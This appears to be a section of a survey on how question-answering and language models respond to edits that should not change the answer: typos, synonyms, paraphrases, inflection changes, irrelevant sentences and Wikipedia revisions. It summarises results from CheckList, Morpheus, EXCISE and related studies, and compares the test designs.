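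## Edits that should not matter: synonyms, paraphrases, typos and irrelevant sentences

Swapping two letters in the question, substituting a synonym, paraphrasing or adding an irrelevant sentence should not change the right answer, although inserting "almost" can. A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer after an edit that leaves the right answer unchanged.

These tests need no labelled answers, but the failure rate can overstate the problem because the edit may have changed the meaning, or the model may have given the same answer with different span boundaries.

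### Small edits in CheckList

CheckList tests span models by making small edits to real SQuAD questions and passages. It swaps two neighbouring letters in the question, shortens "What is" to "What's", adds an unrelated sentence to the passage, or replaces a name wherever it occurs. If the replaced name is the answer, the model should return the new name.

Ribeiro and colleagues reported two of these tests for BERT-large. Bartolo and colleagues ran more of them on RoBERTa-large with the four training sets described earlier. The table gives failure rates in percent, with standard deviations over six runs in brackets:

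| Test | BERT-large, SQuAD only | RoBERTa-large, SQuAD only | With AdversarialQA | With synthetic | With more synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic synonyms | – | 0.3 (0.1) | 0.2 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.1) | 2.1 (2.1) |
| Contraction in the question | – | 3.6 (1.4) | 5.0 (1.3) | 1.6 (0.6) | 1.8 (0.5) |
| Changed personal name | – | 9.1 (1.5) | 10.2 (0.9) | 4.8 (0.6) | 5.6 (0.7) |
| Typo in the question | 11.6 | 12.5 (1.5) | 12.8 (0.9) | 7.0 (1.0) | 8.1 (0.5) |
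| Random sentence added | 9.8 | 14.9 (3.3) | 14.5 (1.8) | 6.3 (1.0) | 8.4 (0.8) |
| Changed location | – | 15.0 (2.2) | 14.6 (0.4) | 8.2 (0.9) | 8.7 (1.0) |

RoBERTa was far better than BERT at "Who is taller?", but it was no more robust to typos or random sentences. Training on AdversarialQA also made no clear difference to any of these rates, although it had nearly eliminated RoBERTa's failures on antonyms and the order of events. People who try to fool a model write questions that need careful reading, and training on such questions gives the model little exposure to misspelled words.

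Synthetic data reduced the failure rates on the five edits by between 44% and 58%. Part of that reduction may reflect better general performance, since the models with synthetic data averaged 94.3 F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions and the other two about 90. If a model scores the right span well above other spans, a small edit is less likely to change its answer. Another 1.5 million questions on other passages brought no further improvement.

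### Two ways to test a synonym

The synonym test in the table is a minimum functionality test. A typical passage is "Samuel is very intelligent. Samantha is very happy", with the question "Who is joyful?". The model must answer "Samantha" to pass. An invariance test would ask both "Who is happy?" and "Who is joyful?", and a model that answered "Samuel" both times would pass.

The choice between the two designs can greatly affect the failure rate, as Ribeiro and colleagues' results for duplicate questions on Quora show. RoBERTa-base failed 39.2% of simple synonym pairs in a minimum functionality test. It failed only 12.7% when a program replaced words with synonyms in real pairs, because it only had to keep its earlier prediction to pass. Some of those replacements were also very mild, such as "organised" for "organized".

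To make edits like these, CheckList can combine WordNet's synonym lists with a language model's suggestions, so that the new word also fits the sentence.

RoBERTa-large's failure rate of 0.3% shows only that it can link "joyful" to "happy" when the alternative is "intelligent", so an encoder that confuses opposites could still pass. "Samuel is very sad. Samantha is very happy" would be a harder test, because the vectors for "sad" and "joyful" are also close in many word embeddings.

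### When a new span is a new answer

Ribeiro and colleagues and Bartolo and colleagues each print examples of failures. They range from harmless changes to plain errors, and one is an improvement:

| Edit | Question | Before | After | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | What role does oxygen play in combustion? | oxidant, not the fuel | oxidant | only the boundary |
| "What is" to "What's" | the oldest known rock | the Acasta gneiss of the Slave craton | Slave craton | from the rock to the piece of crust it belongs to |
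| "duty" to "udty" | the ideal duty of a Newcomen engine | 7 million | 5 million | a different figure |
| Random sentence | the largest main branch of the Rhine | Waal | Boven Merwede | from the start of the branch to a later stretch |
| "Youngstown" to "Thornton" | an Ohio town with ABC stations | Youngstown | WYTV | from a town to a television station |
| "Mya" to "Kelsey" | how long savannah areas have been expanding | 66 | 34 million years | from wrong to right |

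In the last case, "Mya" stood for "million years ago", but the program treated it as a first name. The edit made the passage worse, yet the model's new answer was the correct one. An invariance test still counts the changed answer as a failure.

F1 can't reliably separate boundary changes from real errors. If we score each new answer against the old one, "oxidant" gets 0.50, because the old answer has three words once the scoring script drops "the". "Slave craton" gets 0.57, although it names the wrong thing. Any cut-off low enough to allow the harmless change would also allow the error.

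A better method is to check both answers against the reference and accept any span that names the same thing. The tester can then count how many answers went from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. If 5% go each way and no others change, the failure rate is 10% but accuracy stays the same. Both figures are worth reporting, because the model is still unreliable for a user who types "What's".

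### Changing the endings of words

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2020), in *It's Morphin' Time!*, tested edits that resemble errors made by second-language English speakers. When "When is the suspended team scheduled to return?" was changed to "When are the suspended team schedule to returned?", the model's answer changed from "2018" to no answer.

Their program, Morpheus, goes through the nouns, verbs and adjectives one at a time. It tries each word's other inflected forms, usually fewer than five, and keeps the one that most increases the model's loss. Each change stays in place while the program moves to the next word. To preserve the meaning, it replaces nouns only with nouns, verbs only with verbs and adjectives only with adjectives. The search stops once the model's score on the question is zero. If the program reaches the end of the sentence first, it makes another pass in the opposite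 direction.

The table gives F1 on answerable questions. For comparison, Tan and colleagues also gave every eligible word a random inflection:

| Model | Training data | Unedited | Random inflections | Morpheus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF with fixed word vectors | SQuAD 1.1 | 78.7 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| BERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 82.8 |
| SpanBERT | SQuAD 1.1 | 91.9 | 91.6 | 82.9 |
| BERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 57.5 |
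| SpanBERT | SQuAD 2.0 | 88.5 | 84.9 | 69.5 |

SpanBERT, a relative of BERT whose pretraining focuses on spans, lost only 0.3 points to random inflections when trained on SQuAD 1.1, but 9.0 points to inflections that Morpheus selected to make it fail. The random figure is a better guide to how the model would handle ordinary mistakes, because real writers don't choose their errors to mislead it.

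The models that can abstain lost the most points. On answerable questions, BERT lost 10.4 points when trained on SQuAD 1.1 and 23.7 when trained on SQuAD 2.0. On all questions, including the unanswerable ones, the SQuAD 2.0 model fell from 81.5 to 67.2. About half of these questions are unanswerable, so its score on that half must have fallen only from about 82 to 77. The clumsy wording therefore mostly made the model abstain more often. Tan and colleagues suggest that learning to abstain leaves less room for variation around each answer. A garbled question matches the passage less well, so the best span may score below "no answer".

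Tan and colleagues checked 130 of the edited questions that had lowered a model's F1 by more than 50 points. Three crowdworkers judged each one. In 93% of their judgements, they rated the edited question at least somewhat likely to mean the same as the original, and in 6% they said no human would have written it. Native speakers from the United States were stricter, and their figures were 84% and 14%. Both groups rated the meaning "likely" or "highly likely" to be the same in only a little over 70% of judgements, so some of the drop in F1 may come from questions whose meaning had changed.

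Retraining repaired most of the weakness. Tan and colleagues counted which inflections the successful attacks had used, then inflected training examples at random with the same frequencies. After four more passes through this enlarged training set, SpanBERT scored 87.1 on all unedited questions, down from 87.7. A new Morpheus search against the retrained model lowered its score to 84.7, compared with 73.3 before retraining. The frequencies came from the development questions used for testing, which may have helped slightly, but the training data contained none of those questions or their answers.

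### Noise and paraphrases in the passage

The passage offers far more text to disturb. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021), in *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, left the answer itself intact and edited the text around it in three ways:

- **Characters:** they replaced 25% of the characters with Unicode symbols that look identical to a reader.
- **Words:** they replaced 25% of the words with the nearest neighbour in GloVe, the word vectors that AddSent also uses.
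- **Sentences:** a paraphrasing program rewrote every sentence that did not contain the answer.

They counted errors on SQuAD for BERT and for a version of BiDAF built on ELMo, an encoder slightly older than BERT:

| Edit to the test passages | BiDAF with ELMo | BERT | BERT, half its training passages edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,732 | 1,732 | – |
| Lookalike characters | 7,879 | 4,028 | 1,931 |
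| Neighbouring words | 5,039 | 2,981 | 2,858 |
| Paraphrased sentences | 3,737 | 1,766 | 1,951 |

Replacing letters with lookalikes, a change people can't see, did the most harm. A lookalike letter has a different character code, so the software splits a familiar word into pieces that were rare or absent in the encoder's training data. Training on passages with these substitutions removed nearly all the extra errors. A developer could also convert the lookalikes back to ordinary letters before passing the text to the model.

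Word replacement raised BERT's errors by 72%, but many of the replacements did not preserve the meaning. In one sentence about physics, "microscopic conservative forces" became "insects conservative troops". Two annotators judged 100 edited passages and found that the text kept its meaning in 65% of cases with replaced words and 83% with paraphrased sentences. Some of the additional errors may therefore be reasonable responses to text whose meaning had changed.

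Ordinary paraphrasing added only 34 errors for BERT, perhaps because the sentence with the answer did not change. Wu and colleagues then targeted the words that mattered most to the model. They found the top five by deleting the words of the passage one at a time, and told the paraphraser to avoid them. On 1,000 questions, F1 fell from 89.96 to 84.55.

One published example of a targeted paraphrase is doubtful because the edit removes evidence that the question depends on. The question asks who led the Broncos with 105 receptions. The original passage gives that number for Demaryius Thomas, but the paraphrase omits it and calls him a "veteran earman" instead of a receiver. The model switched its answer to Emmanuel Sanders, but a reader could no longer confirm from the paraphrased sentence that Thomas made 105 receptions.

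### Rewording the question

*Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019) tests models on two sets of paraphrased SQuAD questions. Questions in the first set stay close to the original wording. Those in the second use words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage, which could lead a model that relies on word overlap to choose that answer.

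*Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (2022) reports that its training method raised BERT's F1 by 1.0 point on the close paraphrases, 4.2 on the misleading ones and 4.1 on AddSent. The similar gains on the last two fit the idea that both tests exploit a preference for matching words, though a set with more errors also leaves more room for improvement.

Gan and Ng also retrained models on automatic paraphrases. Their neural paraphraser takes a question and a set of suggested phrases and generates several new versions of the question. This makes it practical to paraphrase a large training set, but any faulty paraphrase keeps the original answer as its label.

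In 2018, two years before CheckList, Ribeiro and colleagues found a less laborious way to involve people in the check, producing what they called semantically equivalent adversarial rules. Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020) describe the method in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of their study. The method translates sentences into a foreign language and back to obtain paraphrases, then extracts general rules from the differences, and people judge whether the meaning stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the rules to reading comprehension, questions about images and sentiment analysis.

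A rule saves work because it can edit thousands of questions, but it can be wrong for a few of them. For instance, replacing "What" with "Which" works in "What city is the capital?" but not in "What is Oslo?".

Another option is to use only questions that people wrote. Alting von Geusau and Bloem, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Question-Answering Models to Paraphrased Questions*, paired SQuAD development questions that have similar meanings but different syntax. Wikipedia's revision history also provides human-written edits to passages. Neither source produces garbled text, but two questions with similar meanings may still have different answers, so someone has to check the pairs.

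### Irrelevant sentences and near-matches

CheckList's random sentence and AddSent's distractor both leave the right answer unchanged, but they disturb a model differently. Here are some invented total scores for the passage "Anna Berg moved to Oslo in 1990" and the question "Where did Anna Berg move in 1990?":

| Candidate | Nothing added | "The harbour freezes in winter." | "Anna Lund moved to Lima in 1991." |
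|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| to Oslo | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| The harbour | – | 2.0 | – |
| Lima | – | – | 9.1 |

The harbour sentence contains no strong competing answer, but the encoder recomputes every vector when the text changes. The scores for "Oslo" and "to Oslo" are so close that a shift of 0.3 points is enough to change which one the model picks. The sentence about Anna Lund adds a strong new candidate, and the model's answer becomes wrong.

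The published failures are consistent with this. Adding the random sentence changed RoBERTa's answer from "Waal" to "Boven Merwede", and both names were in the original passage. With AddSent, nearly all the wrong answers that Jia and Liang counted came from the added sentence.

The amount of damage is harder to compare, because CheckList counts any changed answer and AddSent measures lost F1. BERT-large changed 9.8% of its answers after a random sentence was added, which would lower F1 by at most 9.8 points, even if every changed answer went from fully correct to fully wrong. A BERT model in *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* lost 35.2 points on AddOneSent. That model may have been smaller, but the gap is still large. For RoBERTa-large the comparison is inconclusive, since its upper limit for random sentences is 14.9 points and it lost 12.9 on AddOneSent in *InfoBERT*'s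 evaluation.

#### How much text, what kind and where

Khan and T (2026) varied irrelevant text more systematically in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* Their model, Laya, chooses one of several options, such as whether a message is positive, neutral or negative. Because this is classification, Laya can't copy a wrong span from the added text. The results show how irrelevant text can disturb an encoder, but not how often a span model would choose a wrong answer.

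They took 177 short texts from five tasks and surrounded each with filler. The input window was large enough to hold everything. These are the percentages of correct answers for the released version of Laya, averaged over different positions of the original text:

| Filler | None | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic sentences | 79 | 65 | 61 | 57 |
| Office notices | 79 | 61 | 52 | 52 |
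| Texts from the other tasks | 79 | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Most of the loss came with the first 100 tokens. Texts from the other tasks caused the largest loss, although they were also irrelevant to the question. Unlike a notice about room bookings, they resemble the inputs that Laya normally judges.

Filler that resembled the text was not always more harmful. For the sentiment task, Khan and T also surrounded clearly positive or negative texts with neutral ones from the same task. The released model's accuracy fell from 100% to 88% with 800 tokens of this filler, and the accuracy of a version fine-tuned on short texts fell from 100% to 53%. How much similar filler misleads a model can depend on the model's training as well as on the text.

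The position of the relevant text also affected accuracy. With 800 tokens of office notices, the released model got 62% right when the relevant text came first, 42% when it was in the middle and 51% when it came last. In 1,800-token documents, accuracy was 60.5% when the relevant text was at the very start, but 38.4% when it came after only 100 tokens of notices. Khan and T suggest that the model judges the document as a whole, so it gives a mostly unremarkable document an unremarkable label, but they did not test this. A span model has to pick a specific place in the text, so the position of irrelevant text may affect it differently.

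Khan and T then fine-tuned another version of Laya on long documents padded with office text. Compared with the version trained only on short texts, it scored 19.2 points higher with office notices and 13.2 higher with encyclopaedic sentences, which it had never seen in training. With texts from the other tasks it scored 2.0 points lower, a difference that could be chance. Laya's training thus carried over to unfamiliar neutral text, whereas BiDAF's training on AddSent distractors had helped it little on AddSentMod.

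## Do generative language models fail the same tests?

A span model can only select text from the passage, while a generative model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing on its whole vocabulary. That freedom alone doesn't protect a model, since the T5 models in the football experiment scored in the same range as the span models. Those T5 models had first been trained on thousands of reading questions, whereas a chat model such as GPT-4o usually gets the task from a short written instruction, so its score means something different.

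### Scores, prompts and old test sets

Chat models often answer in full sentences, which the usual metrics punish. Suppose the right answer is "Anna Berg":

| Response | Exact match | F1 | Inclusion match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The taller of the two is Anna Berg. | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| It is Tom, not Anna Berg. | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ms Berg | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Inclusion match counts a response as correct if it contains a reference answer. This is fairer to wordy models, but under it the third response, which is wrong, counts as correct, and the fourth, which is right, counts as incorrect. Inclusion match is still useful for comparing a model's scores before and after an edit, but not for comparing the model with another whose score is an F1.

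Abstaining is also harder to score, because generative models lack a "no answer" token with a threshold. Researchers instead search the response for phrases such as "unanswerable", so a model that declines in unexpected words gets no credit.

A model that hasn't been told it may abstain will tend to answer every question, so any failure reflects both the model and the prompt.

A third complication is that a model may have memorised the answers. SQuAD's questions and answers have been public since 2016, and a model's training text may include them. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without using the passage, so an edit has no effect and the model looks robust. Memorisation could also exaggerate a weakness if it raises the model's score on the original wording but not on the edited version. Template tests largely avoid the problem because they use invented facts, such as whether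 Anna is taller than Tom, which the model can't have memorised from its training text.

### Edits made by Wikipedia's own editors

Most of the tests so far use edits that researchers or their programs devised. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) used edits people had made to Wikipedia for their own reasons. It tested 42 models: 16 span models, four sizes of Flan-T5 (a T5 trained to follow instructions) and 22 large language models, the newest from late 2024.

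All nine of their datasets take their passages from Wikipedia, so a program could match passages to edits:

1. It collects the revision history of each article and compares every version with the one before. It keeps the paragraphs that changed, provided both versions are longer than 500 characters.
2. It looks for the dataset's passages among the older versions. The newer version becomes the edited passage, and if a passage has several, the program picks one at random.
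3. It keeps the pair only if the edited text still contains all the reference answers to at least one question. For an unanswerable question, the plausible wrong answers must still be there.

The questions and reference answers stay the same. The last step checks that the words of the answer still appear in the edited paragraph, but not that they are still the right answer. If an editor corrected the name of a battle's winner and the old name still appeared elsewhere in the paragraph, the pair would pass with a wrong reference answer.

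Ordinary edits did little damage to either kind of model. These are relative changes, in F1 for the span models and Flan-T5 and in inclusion match for the large language models:

| Models | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 span models | −0.2% to −1.0% | −0.4% to −1.5% |
| Flan-T5, four sizes | −0.7% to −1.0% | −0.6% to −1.4% |
| Large language models, six on each dataset | +0.4% to −1.0% | +0.4% to −5.4% |

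The fall of 5.4% belongs to Falcon-7B. No other large language model in the comparison lost more than 1.3%.

Wu and colleagues then studied what made an edit harmful. They took 384 SQuAD 2.0 questions on which at least one span model went from right to wrong after the edit, and 384 that every span model answered correctly before and after it. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. The editor's purpose mattered much less. Edits to grammar and style were the most common kind among the failures, and vandalism sometimes turned a wrong answer into a right one.

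To check whether the models or the questions caused the failures, two people answered the questions for 210 of the edited passages, and a third settled disagreements. They found the expected answer in 86% of cases. Nobody answered the questions from the original passages, so the remaining 14% may include human mistakes and questions that were faulty before the edit.

### Which errors carry over

To test whether generative models make the same errors as span models, Wu and colleagues built two challenge sets from questions where an edit had made at least one span model fail. The sets contain 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. For each pair of older and newer passages, the program kept or swapped their roles, depending on which order made more span models fail. The selection did not use the generative models.

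| Model | SQuAD 1.1 set, before | After | SQuAD 2.0 set, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large (span model, F1) | 92.5 | 78.5 | 86.7 | 73.0 |
| Flan-T5-xl (F1) | 91.6 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 (inclusion match) | 93.2 | 85.9 | 80.1 | 75.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 (inclusion match) | 91.0 | 83.3 | 51.6 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 2024 (inclusion match) | 92.3 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 74.2 |
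| Llama-3.1-8B, 2024 (inclusion match) | 87.6 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 55.4 |

All 26 generative models lost accuracy on both sets, and larger models were not consistently more robust. The span models' losses are partly due to the test's design, because their failures determined the questions. But the generative models' losses are evidence that some errors carry over from span models to generative ones.

It is less clear how many of them are reading errors. GPT-4o's score on the SQuAD 1.1 set corresponds to 218 correct answers before the edits and 201 after, a net loss of 17. If 14% of the edited questions were faulty, as in the human check, that would be about 33 questions, enough to account for all of GPT-4o's net loss and even Llama-3.1-8B's net loss of 32. The human check covered a different sample, though, so the share of faulty questions in the challenge set may be lower.

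Some errors are genuine. One passage lists well-known alumni of the University of Chicago, and the question asks which Goldman Sachs CEO is among them. The answer is Jon Corzine. A later version of the paragraph adds more names, including Jon Winkelried, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B switched their answers from Corzine to Winkelried. The Wikipedia editor wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but the new name works like an AddSent distractor because Winkelried worked at the company in the question but held a different job.

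In another case, an edit only tightened a paragraph about who writes, edits and assembles a report's chapters. The question was who is responsible for publishing materials, which neither version mentions. Mistral-7B abstained on the original but answered with the coordinating lead authors after the edit.

#### Harder questions

Thirteen open models from 2024 or earlier lost more on the other seven datasets than on SQuAD. On the three parts of AdversarialQA, their inclusion match fell by an average of 11% to 13% in relative terms. AdversarialQA uses SQuAD passages, so its questions probably explain why the fall was so much larger than on SQuAD. An edit is more likely to affect the answer when the question depends on several details.

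The reasoning these questions require also makes the results harder to trust. An edit can make a question invalid even when it leaves the words of the answer in place, and the human check did not cover these datasets. The doubt is greatest for DROP, where answers often depend on arithmetic. Performance on DROP fell by 22% on average, but the fall ranged from 8% to 43% across models, and both extremes came from versions of Llama 3.2 that differ in size.

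Wu and colleagues retrained only span models. Adding naturally edited passages to the training data raised DeBERTa-large's F1 score from 78.5 to 81.5 on the edited SQuAD 1.1 challenge passages but lowered it by 0.7 points on the originals. Artificial edits such as swapped letters and deleted words also helped, sometimes more than the natural ones.

The researchers acknowledge that the large language models' training data may have included the test data, but they did not measure how much of it. The revision histories are also public, so the training data could have included both versions of a passage.

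### CheckList's categories on GPT-4o and Gemini

Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, applied most of CheckList's capabilities to GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that require some reasoning, such as whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami, and edited them, mostly by hand. A model passes if its answer stays the same or changes as the researchers expect. In one condition, the model also received a short text with the relevant facts. The table gives pass rates for prompts without examples:

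| Edit | GPT-4o, no text | GPT-4o, with text | Gemini-2.0-Flash, no text | Gemini-2.0-Flash, with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym or related word | 76% | 94% | 74% | 92% |
| Typo | 86% | 94% | 72% | 92% |
| Rephrased question | 86% | 96% | 82% | 92% |
| Negation | 66% | 84% | 60% | 64% |

Both models did better on almost every kind of edit when they were given the text, probably because it supplied the facts. Negation was still the weakest category. With one worked example in the prompt, Gemini's pass rate on negation with the text rose from 64% to 74%, but with several examples it was 64% again. With 50 questions, a rate near 64% is uncertain by about 13 points, so these changes may be due to chance.

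The negation scores have a more serious problem. Under the study's formal rule, negation should reverse the answer, but its example edit changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing. If the researchers applied the rule literally, a model that correctly answers "no" to both the original and edited penguin questions would fail. Two reversals also cancel out in CheckList's "less pessimistic" questions, but here the answer key may not account for it.

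Other listed failures are also doubtful. GPT-4o answered that Orange County requires airplanes to be quiet but not that it requires them to be silent, which is a sensible distinction. Gemini's answer about an applicant with multiple sclerosis is a clearer failure, because it changed when two letters in "sclerosis" were swapped.

The study uses CheckList's categories but not its span tests, so it reports no scores for questions like "Who is taller?" or for intensifiers. A limited search found no results for frontier models released in 2026 on CheckList's span tests, AddSent or the football reports. Such results may exist, but they can't be inferred from the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash.

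### Irrelevant sentences, from arithmetic to medicine

Researchers have been testing generative models with distractors for longer. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to arithmetic problems. A made-up example is "Ruth has 3 boxes of 12 eggs. Her neighbour has 5 hens. How many eggs does Ruth have?" The answer is 36, but a distracted model would use the 5 in its calculation. One of their remedies was to tell the model in the prompt to ignore irrelevant information.

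*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, October 2026) tested that remedy on medical questions, with poor results. It added one irrelevant sentence to each case in MedQA, a set of exam questions that describe a patient's case and offer four answers. "Bystander" distractors attach a medical detail to someone other than the patient, and "nonliteral" ones use a medical term in a joke or metaphor. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B switched from the right answer, "smudge cells", to "teardrop cells" when the case included a sentence about the patient's aunt having a parrot with teardrop-shaped feathers.

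The distractors come from a language model, GPT-OSS-120B:

1. For each of the three wrong options, it writes eight sentences meant to suggest that option.
2. It checks which options each sentence brings to mind. The program drops sentences that suggest the right answer or miss their target.
3. It answers the question with each remaining sentence added. The program keeps the sentence with the largest value of

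   log P(wrong option) − log P(right option)

   and puts it at the end of the case.

Like AddSent, this procedure selects the most harmful of several candidate distractors, but it judges harm by the effect on GPT-OSS-120B rather than on the models being tested. Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the questions, and neither thought any distractor changed the right answer.

Hong and colleagues tested nine open models from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of them, averaged over the two types of distractor. MedDistractQA is an earlier benchmark with the same two types but without the selection of harmful sentences:

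| Model | No distractor | MedDistractQA | New distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.7 | 54.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 77.5 | 70.0 | 57.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 70.9 | 63.4 | 50.7 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 73.3 | 65.2 | 51.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical, reasoning) | 74.6 | 65.5 | 55.1 |

Random guessing would score 25%. Neither medical training nor reasoning before answering prevented the losses, although reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's loss from 29.7 points to 20.5. Most of the wrong answers were the option that the distractor pointed to. The nine models chose that option 2.4 to 3.6 times as often as they did without a distractor.

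Telling three models to ignore irrelevant information changed their scores on these questions by at most half a point. Llama-3.1-8B's written reasoning may explain why, since it dismissed the parrot as irrelevant but then used it as a clue and chose teardrop cells. Asking the models to rewrite the case without irrelevant material raised Llama's score from 40.7% to 55.7%, but Qwen3-8B's by only 2.8 points. Rewriting helped only when it removed the distractor.

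#### What blocking the sentence recovers

A generative model reads the earlier text through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight. Hong and colleagues set the weights on the distractor's tokens to zero throughout the model, so that later tokens could take nothing from them directly. They compared this with masking, which switches off a fixed set of the model's attention components that seem to be involved in distraction. As a control, they also added sentences that pointed to the right answer. These are average percentages of correct answers for four models, which score about 65% with no added sentence:

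| Added sentence points to | No change | Components masked | Sentence blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| a wrong option | 40.8 | 58.8 | 64.4 |
| the right option | 78.5 | 32.9 | 65.0 |

Blocking brought accuracy back to about 65% in both rows, as expected if the sentence no longer has any influence. The second row shows that masking made the models avoid whatever option the sentence suggested, so its good result in the first row does not make it a good remedy.

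In practice nobody marks the distractor. EXCISE therefore blocks each sentence in turn and measures how much the model's lead for its current answer shrinks:

effect of sentence i = lead before blocking − lead with sentence i blocked

Suppose "teardrop cells" scores 6.0 and "smudge cells" 5.0, a lead of 1.0. If blocking the parrot sentence changes the scores to 4.0 and 5.5, the lead becomes −1.5, so the effect is a drop of 2.5. The sentence with the largest effect is the one suspected of causing the model to prefer "teardrop cells".

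The suspect sentence could also describe the key symptom, so EXCISE compares the model's internal vectors for that sentence with those for the rest of the case. It blocks the sentence only if the two sets of vectors are unusually different. Without this check, the method lowered scores by 8 to 10 points on questions that had no distractor.

| Model | With distractor | With EXCISE | No distractor | No distractor, with EXCISE |
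|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 56.4 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3-Meerkat-8B (medical) | 37.7 | 59.2 | 63.0 | 61.5 |

EXCISE recovered 71% to 81% of the answers that a distractor had turned from right to wrong, compared with 90% to 94% when the researchers told the program which sentence to block. EXCISE needs about 25 passes through the model per question and access to the model's internals, so users of a closed commercial model can't apply it themselves.

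The method also relies on the distractor being out of place. It missed bystander sentences more often, perhaps because a relative's medical history is similar to the patient's own. AddSent's sentences closely resemble the question and might be even harder to detect, but Hong and colleagues tested only medical questions.

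## What a failure shows: comparing the test designs

A model that bases a diagnosis on the feathers of an aunt's parrot has clearly made a mistake. Many other failures are harder to interpret, because the tests edit different things in different kinds of text and count failures differently.

The table below compares the main designs, including contrast sets, which Gardner et al. made by editing real test questions and passages by hand (*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, 2020).

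| Test | What changes | Right answer | Text | Control | People tested? | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | a distractor joins the passage | stays the same | SQuAD passage, sentence from a program and crowdworkers | original passage | yes | lost F1, on the worst of up to five versions |
| CheckList, comparatives | nothing, the tester writes new cases | known in advance | templates | none | no | a wrong answer, probably to any question in the case |
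| CheckList, typos and random sentences | question or passage | stays the same | SQuAD, edited by a program | original text | no | any change of answer |
| SQuAD 2.0 | people write a new question | "no answer" | natural | answerable questions, not paired | yes | returning any span |
| Search for altered questions | a name or word in the question | usually "no answer" | SQuAD 2.0, edited by a program | original question | no, but researchers inspected a sample | one altered question that makes the model surer of its old answer |
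| Football reports | a phrase such as "almost" joins the passage | changes | templates and a grammar | original, and a version without the event | yes | a wrong answer where the model got the original and control right |
| Wikipedia revisions | editors change the passage | should stay the same | natural | earlier version | yes | lost F1 or inclusion match |
| Contrast sets | experts change the question or passage | usually changes | natural, edited by hand | original item | yes, on four of ten datasets | lost F1, or any wrong answer in a set |

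Even the method of averaging can change a result. In Bartolo and colleagues' live trial, each crowdworker could write up to 50 questions. If every question counts equally, extra training on AdversarialQA reduced the share that fooled RoBERTa from 21.4% to 15.5%. The published figures average each worker's own rate, so that a few busy workers don't dominate, and show a smaller drop, from 20.7% to 17.6%. The apparent benefit of the extra training is almost twice as large when every question counts equally.

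### Five explanations for a wrong answer

In one CheckList test, the passage is "Taylor became a artist before Christopher did" and the question is who became one last. RoBERTa answered "Taylor". The model may lack the skill being tested, which is connecting "before" with "last", but at least four other causes could produce the same wrong answer.

The model may fail because the text is too unlike its training data. SQuAD passages are encyclopaedia paragraphs, whereas this one is a single sentence about two strangers, with a grammar mistake. A model could interpret "before" correctly in a history article and still fail here. Tests that edit the model's usual kind of passage, such as AddSent and contrast sets, largely avoid this problem, although a clumsy distractor or a misspelled word can also be unfamiliar.

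A template test needs a control to rule out unfamiliar names and short sentences as the cause of a failure. One possibility is to ask the same question about "Christopher became an artist last". If the model answers correctly, the names and short sentences don't explain its failure on the harder version. The football reports have a control of this kind, but it helps only if the model can handle the text at all. Schlegel and colleagues found that models transferred poorly when their training questions were not in natural language or their training passages were not coherent text. When transfer is poor, few cases remain in which the model answers both the original and the control correctly.

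The item itself may be ambiguous or wrong. In another CheckList case, Mary is an "advisor", Alexis is an "adviser", and the question is who is not an advisor. The answer key gives Alexis, but the two are spellings of the same word. Presumably the list of professions included both spellings and the software paired them. The best way to catch such errors is to have people answer a sample of the items. Of the tests in the table, the CheckList span tests most need this check.

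Sometimes a model finds the right information but returns too much of it. When RoBERTa was told that Lauren is a Japanese adviser and asked for her job, it answered "a Japanese adviser" instead of "adviser". The test is meant to show whether a model can tell a profession from a nationality. Models trained only on SQuAD failed 68.8% of it, and those trained with the most synthetic data failed 5.9%. The models may have learned the difference between the two categories, or to return shorter answers.

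The football study's relaxed scoring, which accepts any answer of up to five words that includes the reference answer, works well for names and distances. It would not work for the test about Lauren's job, because "Japanese adviser" contains "adviser" and would always pass. A better check is to ask for her nationality as well. A model that answers "Japanese" to that question and "a Japanese adviser" to the question about her job can tell the two apart.

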